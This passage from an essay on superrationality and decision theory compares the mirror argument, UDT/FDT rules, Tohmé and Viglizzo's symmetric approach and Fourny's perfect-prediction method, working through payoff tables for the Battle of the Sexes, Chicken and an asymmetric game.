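This objection is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. If we swapped the names of Bob's acts there, two players who chose acts with the same name would get 0 and 3, or 3 and 0, so only the usual names put the players in the same position. The objection is also weaker for copies of a program, because their inputs determine which acts count as the same, while two ideally rational strangers have nothing comparable. If both copies see identical screens, they will press the buttons that look the same to them, whatever we call those buttons.

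Sometimes it is better to compare rules for responding to information than to compare single acts, as a game in the online discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a close relative of functional decision theory.) An experimenter tells each player which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does and nothing if neither does. If the instructions differ, twins who press the same button win $100 each, because only one of them obeys. They would win $500 each if both followed the rule "do as you're told".

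It is also a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow this rule. More generally, if two players always receive the same payoff, the best pair of rules must be an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by changing her rule, both would gain, and the original pair would not have been the best. In such games, a player who accepts the mirror argument for rules can get the best result without leaving an equilibrium.

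### Games with no obvious matching outcome

When the players' positions differ, choices with the same label may have little in common. In one of Tohmé and Viglizzo's examples, both players get 0 if both choose *a* and 1 if both choose *b*, but both get 2 if Alice chooses *b* and Bob chooses *a*. Even the best matching choice therefore leaves both players worse off than they could be by choosing differently. For this reason, Tohmé and Viglizzo apply superrationality only to symmetric games.

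They find no superrational solution at all in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but disagree about where:

| | Bob goes to the boxing | Bob goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to the boxing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice goes to the ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both have to follow the same strategy, Alice would like it to be boxing and Bob would like it to be ballet. (The paper gives 1/3 and 2/3 as the players' preferred probabilities of boxing. These are actually the worst ones for them, but the players still disagree.)

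The result depends on what we call the acts. If we call them "insist on my favourite" and "give way", the game becomes symmetric. When both players insist with probability *p*, each expects 3*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 3/4 when *p* is 1/2. So the players do have a shared strategy, although both would do better by meeting at either place.

Tohmé and Viglizzo also describe the beliefs that could lead players to a superrational outcome. A player of a "superrational type" is certain that the others are of the same type and will all choose a particular superrationally justifiable act. This isn't enough to make her choose it, since a player who is certain that the others will cooperate can still defect. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that each player does what she expects the others to do. If only one act is justifiable, everyone chooses it. But critics of the mirror argument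 will ask why a rational player should follow that rule. And if two acts are equally good, players who follow the rule may choose differently, because one may expect everyone to choose the first act and another may expect everyone to choose the second.

Fourny's perfect-prediction method, which repeatedly eliminates any outcome that pays a player less than she could guarantee herself, can handle asymmetric games because it doesn't look for matching acts. One of his examples has these payoffs:

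| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Alice chooses down | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice can guarantee herself 1 by choosing down, and Bob can guarantee himself 1 by choosing right. This eliminates both outcomes on the left, because each gives one of them 0. Choosing up now guarantees Alice 2, which eliminates the outcome that gives her 1. The only remaining outcome is up and right, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 3. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can remain after this process, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

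The method uses only the players' rankings of outcomes, so raising the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 6 makes no difference. It still recommends cooperating with certainty, which is worth 2, because it doesn't allow players to randomise, which would give each an expected payoff of 7/3. It also requires that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the Platonia dilemma or the game in which twins win only by differing. Fourny suggests breaking ties by making small changes to the payoffs, but these arbitrary changes could then determine which player does what.

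Fourny's method eliminates outcomes that give a player less than they could guarantee themselves, and sometimes it eliminates every outcome. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the method eliminates the crash. Without the crash, going straight seems to guarantee 3, and no outcome gives both drivers 3, so the method eliminates the remaining outcomes too. The mirror argument, by contrast, implies that both drivers should swerve. Fourny's method also leaves no outcome in the Battle of the Sexes. He reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three actions per player had a solution.

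Evidential and functional decision theorists don't have to assume that the players will act alike. Under the evidential theory, Alice could go to the boxing if her going were good evidence that Bob would give way, and Spohn's dependency equilibria allow for such correlations. But Bob's similarity to her doesn't provide that evidence, because if both reason alike about their own favourites, her insisting suggests that he will insist too.

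Functional decision theorists could let the shared procedure take each player's position as an input. If Alice and Bob chose a plan before learning who preferred boxing, meeting at the boxing and meeting at the ballet would each be worth 1.5 on average to both players, and two copies of the procedure would break the tie the same way. Once they know their positions, they may still run the same program, but Alice wants it to send them both to the boxing and Bob wants it to send them both to the ballet.
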